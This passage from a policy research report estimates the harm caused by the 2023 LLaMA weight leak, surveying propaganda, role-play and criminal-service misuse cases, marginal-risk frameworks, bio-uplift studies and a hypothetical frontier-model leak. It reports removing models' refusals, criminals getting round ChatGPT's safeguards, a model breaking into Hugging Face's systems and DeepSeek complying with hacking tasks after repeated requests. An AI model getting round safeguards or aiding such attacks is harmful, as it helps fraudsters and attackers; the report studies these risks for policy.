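| Articles | more than 19,000 by March 2024, not counting DC Weekly | no published count |
| Views per month | about 4.7 million | about 5.3 million, May to October 2024 |

The growth in websites is hard to attribute to the server. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network registered 120 new sites between 10 and 12 May, before the server launched that summer. Registering a site does not require a language model, although a model makes it easier to fill the site with articles. McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher at NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation, told the Post that the server led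 to an "explosion of new output", but the Post gave no article count.

The table's view counts come from Sadeghi's totals. The Washington Post described the network's reach as growing "dramatically", from 37.7 million in May to 64 million in October, but the same article also gives 64 million as the total since September 2023. If both figures are running totals, the network gained 37.7 million views in its first eight months and 26.3 million in the next five. The monthly rate would then have risen by about 12% during the last months of a US presidential campaign, when interest in political stories was probably rising anyway.

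One video could account for the whole increase. In October, a video making a fake accusation against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz got nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day, and researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it. If the total includes those views, the rest of the network's material averaged about 4.3 million a month, less than before the server. The language model, which rewrote news articles, had little to do with the video's success.

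The rewritten articles seem to have attracted few readers. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the newest ones had received little or no attention on social media. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists 35 of the network's sites aimed at Americans. Only six of them had carried stories it had made up or been mentioned on social media. The network did expand into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili that year, which would have been harder without a model that could write in those languages.

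By then the network was very likely running an uncensored version of Llama 3. Recorded Future pieced this together from several clues:

- An article from February 2025 included a leftover statement that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023, close to the March 2023 date of one of Meta's 8-billion-parameter models.
- In an interview on French television, Dougan's screen showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models locally.
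- At a public discussion in Moscow, he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.
- A web address linked to him showed the login page of Open WebUI, a chat interface for privately run models.

The company's two leading candidates were Lexi-Uncensored and a version of Dolphin, Hartford's series of uncensored models. These clues make a private Llama model likely, but the choice between the two is mostly a guess based on their popularity.

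The operators still left stray remarks from the model in their articles when they ran it privately, and they struggled to get it to put its answers in the format their software needed. Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions. Its small size is another possible reason, since an 8B model at 4.5 bits per weight takes up only 4.5 GB and would probably be less reliable than OpenAI's much larger models.

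The server's main benefit was that no AI company could cut the network off. Clint Watts of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center told the Post that producing more content in-house also made Dougan less likely to be caught. The server helped the operation survive, but it is unclear how much more the network achieved with it. The most serious political effect in these accounts dates from late 2023, when the network was using OpenAI's model. Several senior Republicans argued that the US should stop funding Ukraine, citing the network's invented story that the country's president had bought two yachts with US aid.

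CopyCop did not need the 2023 leak, since Meta let anyone download Llama 3. But it benefited from the software and uncensored models that developers had built since the leak. If Meta had kept Llama 3 private, Dougan could have used a Dolphin version of one of Mistral's models.

### Exposed llama.cpp servers

Investigators can't see what most people do with models they run privately, but some people accidentally leave their servers open to strangers. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) searched the internet for llama.cpp servers and found about 400 open at any one time.

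llama.cpp has an optional debugging feature, called /slots, that shows the text of the prompts a server is handling. The project's instructions warn against turning it on for a live service. On 117 of the exposed servers, anyone could read the prompts without a password. UpGuard read what was visible but did not send the models any prompts of its own.

Most of the servers showed little activity. Fifty had the same stock question about the uncertainty principle in physics, 44 had no recorded prompt, and a handful contained software tests, quizzes or public documents. Three were running long sexual role-plays. UpGuard checked two of those every minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages in 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children aged 7 to 12.

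The three role-play servers used Midnight-Rose-70B, magnum-72b and L3.3-Nevoria-R1-70b. The largest leaked model had 65 billion parameters, so none of these could be a simple fine-tune of LLaMA. UpGuard does not give their origins, but Midnight-Rose derives from Llama 2, magnum from Alibaba's Qwen and Nevoria from Llama 3.3. The servers' most direct link to the leak is therefore llama.cpp.

UpGuard says that the text did not involve real children, though it may still be illegal in some countries. The company also says that the overall risk of leaked prompts is low because so few llama.cpp servers are exposed. It adds that the prevalence of this kind of text shows how much easier language models have made it to create. Five scenarios on two servers show that people create such text, but not how common it is. The sample included only people who had left their servers open, and they may differ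 from other users.

Ollama had far more exposed servers, about 20,000, almost triple the number two months earlier. UpGuard could not compare how people were using them, because Ollama does not expose prompts in the same way.

### Criminal services and closed models

*Malla* (2024) studies how some criminals sell access to language models. A seller either misuses a company's model or sets up an uncensored one, then adds a simple website and advertises the service to people who want malicious code, phishing emails or fake web pages. Customers pay the seller and use the service much as they would use ChatGPT.

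The study mentions four sources of models for such services: OpenAI's paid service, a Llama service, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored and Pygmalion-13B. Pygmalion-13B is a role-play chatbot that hobbyists fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B in spring 2023. A service that used it would be the most direct link between the leaked generation of models and ordinary crime. But a seller could instead have used Luna, which is based on Llama 2, or found prompts that got round OpenAI's refusals.

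The sale of a service is evidence that someone expected criminals to pay for it, but not of how many did or whether they earned more than they would have by writing their own emails. The same is true of the malicious applications 10a Labs found on GitHub.

People have also misused companies' closed models in similar ways. In their letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, the senators acknowledged that people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene material about children, citing the European police agency Europol and a news report. These were most of the misuses the senators feared from LLaMA, and they had occurred even though ChatGPT refused some requests and OpenAI monitored its use.

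Criminals can also use a closed model through someone else's account. In October 2024 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that people were running sexual chatbots on commercial AI services with stolen cloud credentials. The owner of the account gets the bill. The provider can cancel the credentials once somebody notices, but it can't cut off a downloaded copy of LLaMA this way because the copy runs without an account.

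These cases suggest that the recorded kinds of misuse seldom required a downloadable model. People who ran one privately did not have to get around a company's rules and could not lose access. CopyCop had a state intelligence service to pay for this. A small-time fraudster may have found it easier to use a free ChatGPT account and an innocent-sounding request.

### Why so few cases are known

A record of misuse includes only cases that someone noticed and traced to a model. The table shows how each case was discovered.

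| Case | Model | What exposed it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasedGPT and Tinder | LLaMA | its creator talked to a reporter | racist text and messages copied by hand |
| ChatBIT | LLaMA-13B | its developers published a paper | a research prototype |
| CopyCop, 2023 to early 2024 | OpenAI's models | text left in articles by mistake | more articles, and invented stories that politicians repeated |
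| CopyCop, 2025 | probably a Llama 3 derivative | leftover text and the operator's own remarks | more sites and languages |
| Role-play servers | derivatives of Llama 2, Llama 3.3 and Qwen | owners left the prompts readable | sexual text, some of it about fictional children |
| Criminal services | OpenAI's models and derivatives of LLaMA and Llama 2 | sellers advertised them | tools for sale |

In every case in the table, the people responsible either made a mistake or wanted publicity. A fraudster who runs a model at home, reads each message before sending it and tells nobody would not appear there.

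Companies can search the conversations on their own services for abuse and publish what they find, but they cannot see how people use models on private computers. Misuse of closed models is therefore more likely to become known, so a larger number of recorded cases does not prove that it is more common.

The text of a message, especially a short email, rarely identifies the model that wrote it either. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers makes identification harder because it teaches a LLaMA derivative to write like ChatGPT. Recorded Future first noticed CopyCop's use of AI through phrases such as "an AI language model", but a chatbot like Vicuna could learn that phrase, or the wrong name for itself, from its training data. Even a bot that investigators can talk to can be hard to identify. Shawn Presser, who had used LLaMA himself, told Vice only that BasedGPT was probably using LLaMA, after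 he recognised a setting in a screenshot.

An empty record is weak evidence that misuse was rare if misuse is seldom exposed. Suppose each group misusing LLaMA had a 1% chance of being publicly linked to the model. The chance that none came to light would be about 37% with 100 such groups (0.99^100) and about 90% with 10, so an empty record would be only about 2.5 times as likely with 10 groups as with 100. With a 10% chance of exposure, it would be about 13,000 times as likely. Nobody has measured the real chance, and it probably differs greatly between a public chatbot and a private scam.

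This makes the predictions of March 2023 hard to judge. These cases don't clearly confirm Jeffrey Ladish's warning about personalised spam and phishing, which gHacks' *Brace for impact* quoted at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that underreporting explained the lack of cases, because the press had caught so many students and websites using AI. But students and websites often had little reason to hide which tool they used, and teachers and readers could see the results.

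The cases that did come to light give the two Princeton researchers' argument more support. In these cases, being able to produce more text did not by itself cause much more harm. The Tinder project was clumsy, ChatBIT had no proven military use, and CopyCop's rewritten articles got little attention compared with the stories its staff invented.

The absence of reports is also better evidence about some harms than others. If someone used a model to plan an attack that killed many people, police would probably search the attacker's computer and find the model. Very few scam emails lead to that kind of search.

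## Estimating the harm the leak caused

The harm the leak caused is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the leak, usually called counterfactual harm. If a fraudster stole $1,000 with help from a LLaMA chatbot and would have stolen $900 with help from ChatGPT, the leak caused $100 of the harm.

Nobody can observe the second amount, and "without the leak" can mean several things.

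### Four alternatives to the leak

| What happens instead | What the comparison measures | Direct harm on this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta never trains LLaMA | the effect of LLaMA's existence | largest |
| Meta restricts LLaMA and nobody leaks it | the effect of public access to the weights | lasts until the public can lawfully download an equal model |
| Someone else leaks it some weeks later | the effect of llamanon's decision | a few weeks' worth |
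| Meta lets anyone download it on 24 February | the effect of a leak compared with an open release | about zero, perhaps less |

Comparing the leak with a world without LLaMA attributes too much to it, because that world would also lack Meta's paper and chatbots such as Alpaca, whose developers almost certainly got the weights from Meta. The leak may have done slightly less direct harm than an open release would have, because the public got the weights a week later and GitHub and Hugging Face removed some copies.

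To judge llamanon, the leak should be compared with a later one, since a second leaker would probably have appeared within weeks. Meta should be judged against a restricted release that never leaked, which it could have achieved by keeping the weights on its own machines. The estimates below use that comparison unless otherwise noted.

### Marginal risk

Researchers who study future releases face a similar problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the misuse risk they add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps, illustrated here with scam emails written by a LLaMA chatbot:

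1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is a small-time fraudster who writes personalised messages on a home computer.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already wrote scam emails by hand or with ChatGPT.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, which can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it.
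4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. For example, does LLaMA help the fraudster deceive more people than ChatGPT would?
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. Email companies might use language models to improve their filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the fraudster can get ChatGPT to write the emails.

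Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open one. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model on one person's face and share the result with people who had no technical skill, and this had already hurt people.

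They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The incomplete studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

The paper has 25 authors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, whose organisations had published open models. Even so, they acknowledged that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse and that, because it does not weigh risks against benefits, it cannot settle whether to release a model. They also accepted that a developer can compare an open release with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the model as a service. The developer then has to examine how well the service's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do.

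The US government adopted the idea that year. An executive order had told the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models, and its telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the report in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
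- It comes from future open-weight models and exceeds the risk from those already public.

These conditions suit a government deciding what to do next, but they would leave out much of the leak's effect. LLaMA-7B is too small to meet the second condition, and under the third, the whole LLaMA family was part of the baseline by 2024. A leak can therefore make the next release look safer. For example, Llama 2 had a smaller lead over the models already available because LLaMA-65B had leaked.

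NTIA warned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also warned that evidence justifying restrictions on a model might appear only after its release. NTIA acknowledged in its report that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). In its announcement, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them. FedScoop reported that the agency wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence first, and left open the possibility of restricting access later.

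### When small increases add up

Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Bengio and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects for the same reason to judging each open-weight release against the last, which it calls a "slippery slope".

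The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that developers can make each increase in risk look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Several developers can also add risk at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each company can call its own share minor.

The post first suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each would account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A reader replied with a counterexample in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. With three it is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The writer accepted the correction and added a footnote. But the example also supports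 the post's main complaint, because the third developer adds little risk to a situation that nobody should accept.

Companies can also lower each other's safety standards by measuring themselves against competitors. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, some companies' safety policies let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI warns that a single company could then cause many others to lower their standards at once. Companies may also misjudge a competitor's model. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if every company's model is equally risky.

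There are reasonable arguments for assessing marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues note that it helps keep restrictions proportionate to the risk a model poses, and that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If spam filters improve as fast as the models that write spam, ten releases may add little risk in total. But this depends on the defences improving, which a comparison between two models cannot establish.

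A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of companies' safety policies found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same problem. A developer could report the increase in risk over each baseline, so that a small increase over last year's models does not hide a large one since 2023.

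*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) argues that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because users fine-tune the model afterwards. LLaMA, for example, was an awkward base model in early March 2023, but by May people could download chatbots built on it, some with the refusals removed. The framework recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

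The objection about accumulation is a strong argument against using marginal risk to approve release after release. It is much weaker against using a marginal comparison to estimate the harm one past leak caused, because a leak can add little even if the series it belongs to added a lot.

### A rough estimate of the direct harm

A simple formula for the harm people did with the leaked models is:

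direct harm ≈ A × r × m × T

- A is the number of people who used the leaked models to harm others.
- r is the number of harmful uses per person per month.
- m is the extra harm per use, compared with the best alternative that the person had.
- T is the replacement time in months, after which people could lawfully download an equally capable model.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also breaks risk into factors. It first uses historical rates and case studies to estimate what each factor would be if language models were not involved, and then estimates how much the models add. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), treats phishing, data theft and ransomware as separate scenarios. Separate scenarios are more realistic than one formula for every kind of misuse, but the formula is enough to show which unknowns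 matter most.

The numbers in this example about scam messages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 1,000 people each sent 1,000 messages a month, and that if they had used the best alternative, one message in 10,000 would have cost a victim $1,000. That is an average loss of 10 cents per message. If the leaked model made messages 50% more effective, the extra loss per message, m, is 5 cents. The extra harm is then 1,000 × 1,000 × $0.05, or $50,000 a month.

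| Replacement time | When it would apply | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | MPT-7B counts as a match for LLaMA | $100,000 |
| 4.5 months | Llama 2 is the first match | $225,000 |
| 12 months | lawful models take much longer to arrive | $600,000 |

The estimated harm is proportional to T, so it varies by a factor of six across these replacement times. In the next table, one input varies at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

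| Input | Low | Middle | High | Direct harm, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful users (A) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $22,500 to $2.25 million |
| Uses per month (r) | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | $45,000 to $1.125 million |
| Extra harm per use (m) | $0.0005 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $2,250 to $2.25 million |
| Months to replacement (T) | 2 | 4.5 | 12 | $100,000 to $600,000 |

The estimate depends most on the extra harm per use, m, because it has the widest plausible range, a factor of 1,000 here. If ChatGPT would have written an equally good message, m is zero and the leak added no harm, however many messages people sent. If Narayanan and Kapoor were right that writing costs hardly limit spammers, m is near zero for ordinary spam, but it could be much higher for someone who wanted text that ChatGPT reliably refused to write.

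A model can also let someone send more messages. If they would not otherwise have sent a message, it counts in full, at 15 cents in this example instead of 5. The propaganda site DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it began using OpenAI's model, so about 58% of its later output was extra. But that figure compares using a language model with copying articles almost word for word. Someone who could use ChatGPT anyway might have sent just as many messages without LLaMA.

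Better data on A and r would help too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called for companies that host language models to publish audits of how people abuse the models, and for social media companies to report how much machine-written text they find. Such figures would help narrow the range by showing how common each kind of abuse was on hosted services, though they would not count people running LLaMA at home.

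The choice of alternative mostly affects T. If someone else would have leaked LLaMA three weeks later, llamanon's decision caused about $35,000 of harm at the middle values, rather than $225,000. Compared with an open release on 24 February, the leak reduced harm by about $12,000, because it came a week later.

The formula works poorly for rare disasters because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the leak would lead to an attack costing $10 billion would add $1 million to the expected harm, more than four times the middle estimate for scams. There is no evidence that LLaMA created a risk that large, and the models of 2023 were probably too weak to do so. But the potential for such large losses is one reason researchers have tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

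### Measuring the extra harm per use

Gopal and colleagues' 2023 experiment shows how hard m is to measure. People posing as bioterrorists questioned Llama 2 and a version altered to remove its refusals, and they could also search the web. The researchers checked the conversations against a private list of the information a bioterrorist would need. One participant came very close to obtaining all of it, and all but one of the participants found the altered model much more helpful than the standard one.

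This is good evidence that removing refusals makes a model more willing to help. But the experiment had no group that used only a search engine, so it does not show that the altered model made participants more capable. Without the model, they might have found the same facts just as quickly through web searches, or not found them at all. Kapoor and colleagues counted this study among the six incomplete ones.

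Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already on the internet, and replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They were concerned that a model can explain difficult material, save people from reading many separate pages and make a plan seem feasible, which could affect whether someone attempts it. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by adding a group that used only search and comparing how quickly and how far each group got. They also thought that models of the time were arguably not yet dangerous enough for public release to do more harm than good, and their warning was mainly about future models.

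The closest controlled evidence for models of that period comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

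Newer studies are larger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without leading language models. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

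So few people finished that these percentages are weak evidence, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even a trial of this size is compatible with the models having slightly hindered people or having more than doubled their chances. Participants with language models tended to get further through the steps, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

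The benefit was much larger in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The language models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

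The contrast suggests that when a task requires manual skill, knowing what to do is only part of the difficulty. People running scams or spreading propaganda mostly need text, so they don't face this barrier. Laboratory results may therefore understate how much a model helps them, although biology problems are a poor test of whether a message deceives anyone.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether a language model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used the model, and a third started with a search engine and revised its plans with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them, and the researchers had decided in advance what would count as a meaningful improvement. The plans sometimes contained expert-quality instructions, but the study confirmed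 a meaningful improvement only for radiological attacks, so judging the model's output alone would have exaggerated how much it helped.

These designs are much better than the 2023 experiment at showing what a model adds to a web search, but they do not measure m for the leak, because LLaMA's users could also use ChatGPT. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that comparing a new language model with existing ones can be more useful than comparing it with the web. None of these studies made that comparison for LLaMA, which would have meant giving one group a search engine and ChatGPT, giving another the same tools plus an uncensored LLaMA chatbot, and measuring how well each could write scams or propaganda.

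### Indirect effects and benefits

The direct term leaves out what people did with later models because of the leak. The software that programmers wrote to run and fine-tune LLaMA also worked with legally released models, so its effects continued after Llama 2 replaced LLaMA.

The leak probably made these tools available a few weeks to four months earlier. If misuse that depended on them caused $50,000 of harm a month, an advance of one to four months would add $50,000 to $200,000. Some of that harm is already counted in the direct term, because people ran the leaked models with the same tools. The leak may also have made companies and hobbyists more comfortable with publishing capable models, but there is no obvious way to quantify that effect.

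Meta's later releases could matter far more. Suppose, again only for illustration, that misuse of the Llama models from July 2023 to April 2026 caused $100,000 a month more harm than people would have done with other available models. The table takes the part of this harm credited to the leak and adds it to $225,000, the middle estimate of direct harm.

| Assumed effect of the leak on Meta | Indirect harm | Total |
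|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | $225,000 |
| Llama 2 came out six months earlier | $600,000 | $825,000 |
| a 50% chance that Meta would otherwise have released none of these models | $1.65 million | $1.875 million |
| Meta would certainly have released none of them | $3.3 million | $3.525 million |

The total rises almost sixteenfold without any change in what people did with the leaked files. The last row is hard to defend. The evidence about Meta's motives fits the second row best, since the company had strong reasons of its own to publish Llama 2.

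If we assume the leak led to Llama 2, the replacement time also rises from four and a half months to between six and seven. The table already counts harm from July onwards as indirect, so adding the extra months to the direct term would count that harm twice.

Anyone who blames the leak for the harm done with Llama 2 must also credit it with that model's benefits. Kapoor and colleagues write that several kinds of research on how models work and on their security and safety require the weights. Companies that sell access to a model often retire it, which prevents others from repeating experiments on it, and their filters can block legitimate research on toxic speech. Organisations can also use an open-weight model without sending private data to another company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that groups with little money can adapt such models to languages with few speakers.

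The LLaMA leak probably contributed less to safety research than the release of Llama 2 did, because Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to many academics. Researchers could get Llama 2 without an application and study its trained refusals, which LLaMA lacked.

Including these benefits could reverse the result. If the later Llama models produced $150,000 of benefits a month and $100,000 of harm, full credit for 33 months would add a net benefit of $1.65 million, more than the $225,000 of direct harm. If the benefits were only $50,000 a month, full credit would add a net harm of the same size. Nobody has a reliable figure for either the benefits or the harm, and some research contributed to both. The research behind abliteration, the quick way of editing out refusals, also helped explain how safety training works.

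## How a leak today would differ

If someone posted the weights of a leading closed model online in late 2026, the biggest difference from the LLaMA leak would be what people could do with the model. LLaMA wrote worse text than ChatGPT, which was free to use. The best closed models of 2026 can carry out much of a cyberattack without human help. But far fewer people could run the leaked model at home. An equally good model that anyone could lawfully download would probably take about as long to appear as one did in 2023.

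### What the model could do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack simulated computer networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023. The simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, so real ones should be harder to break into.

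In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) wrote that the research group Epoch AI had already expected leading models to be capable of this, based on expert assessments and test results.

The least certain input in estimating the harm from LLaMA was how much more harm each use did than the best alternative would have done. People can already pay to use leading closed models, so a leak of one today would mainly remove the developer's controls, such as monitoring and account bans. These controls probably prevent more hacking than scam writing, because a request for help breaking into a company's network is harder to disguise than a request for a friendly email to use in a scam.

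The other alternative is an open-weight model with its refusals removed. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals can lawfully download GLM-5.3, so a leak would add only the attacks that it cannot carry out, or carries out less reliably.

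### The lead over open-weight models

If a closed model leaked on its release day, its replacement time would be how long open-weight models took to match it. Several groups have estimated this gap.

| Measured by | Ability tested | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
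| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These gaps are similar to LLaMA-65B's replacement time of four and a half months. The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, which would make it look closer to the best models than it is.

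The gap could also widen. AISI's comparison covers closed models released up to February 2026, and the institute warns that the comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that followed in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If the developer had not yet released the leaked model, the replacement time would be even longer.

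AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. A leak would take away that time. Losing it mattered much less in 2023 because LLaMA was no better at attacking computers than tools already on sale.

### Running and altering the model

AI companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but the largest open-weight models give some idea. Tunguz (2026) lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, 43 times as many as LLaMA-65B. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Running it would require four of the 512 GB desktop machines that Meta used to demonstrate Muse Spark Open, at a total cost of about $89,000. The full set of LLaMA models took about six hours to download by torrent.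 At the same speed, a 16-bit copy of a model this large would take six days.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. But it adds that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. People without the hardware can rent access to a lawfully released open-weight model from many hosting companies. Reputable hosts would refuse to run a stolen one, so most people who wanted it would need a criminal service.

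Software might also cause a delay. Meta had published LLaMA's design, but a closed model could have an undocumented one that today's tools do not support. If the weights leaked alone, someone would have to work out how to run them.

Refusals would be a smaller obstacle, since programmers can now remove them from many models within minutes. The separate filters that check requests and answers run on the company's servers and would not come with the weights. When AISI tested open-weight models, safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied when the request was repeated a few times.

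The table puts these differences into the formula used earlier for LLaMA. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Input | Scams with LLaMA | Break-ins with a leaked leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users | 1,000 | 20 |
| Uses per user per month | 1,000 messages | 1 break-in |
| Extra harm per use | $0.05 | $1 million |
| Months to replacement | 4.5 | 5 |
| Direct harm | $225,000 | $100 million |

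The second leak has a fiftieth as many users but does more than 400 times as much harm. If those users could have carried out 90% of the break-ins with GLM-5.3, the total would fall to $10 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much better the leaked model is at the particular crime than the best legally available one.

### Other leaks

Another commercially valuable model leaked before LLaMA. NovelAI, a subscription service, launched an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers broke into its server and published the model and its training code. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, sent GitHub takedown notices, and in one it complained that the same user had distributed the material a second time.

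There is an estimate of what this leak caused, which the LLaMA case lacks. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied 197,068 orders on a Chinese website where customers commission pictures from artists. The study compared anime character art, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpaper images, which it could not. It subtracted the change in the wallpaper market from the change in the anime market to cancel out anything that affected both. This works if the two markets would have moved in parallel without the leak, as they had before it.

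The paper reports that the leak cut average prices by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised revenue by 56%. These figures are inconsistent as ordinary percentages, because the changes in prices and orders would reduce revenue by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). They are consistent as differences in natural logarithms, a common way to report such results, which would mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 75%. Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the orders after it.

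The study measures effects on a market, not misuse, and does not estimate how soon a lawful model would have had the same effect. The study was possible because Chinese customers had little access to such tools before the leak. LLaMA came out when ChatGPT was already widely used, so it would be hard to find a comparable group that language models had not yet affected.

The next well-known leak involved the French company Mistral. On about 28 January 2024, someone posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch did not demand its removal, and commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might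 consider attribution".

In most early community tests, miqu did as well as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder. The leak probably added little, because Mixtral was already available to everyone. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source, but it did not stop people from using the model.

LLaMA and miqu both leaked through people who had received a copy with the developer's permission. The leading companies now mostly sell access to models on their own servers, which leaves far fewer recipients who could leak a copy. That may be why no comparably prominent leak of a closed language model's weights seems to have followed miqu. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the underlying model's weights, as OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese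 Firms* (2026) records. Public leaks have been rarer than LLaMA's first week might have suggested, but the record would not include leaks that nobody chose to make public.

### Secret theft

A government that stole a leading model would have good reasons not to publish it, because doing so would give the model to rival governments and alert the victim, who could then close the security hole. A criminal group might also keep the model to itself, or it might sell the model privately or threaten to release it.

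| | Public leak | Secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | anyone with the hardware | the state and those it chooses |
| When the developer finds out | probably within days | perhaps never |
| When the advantage ends | when the public can lawfully download an equal model | when the state could have built or obtained an equal model itself |
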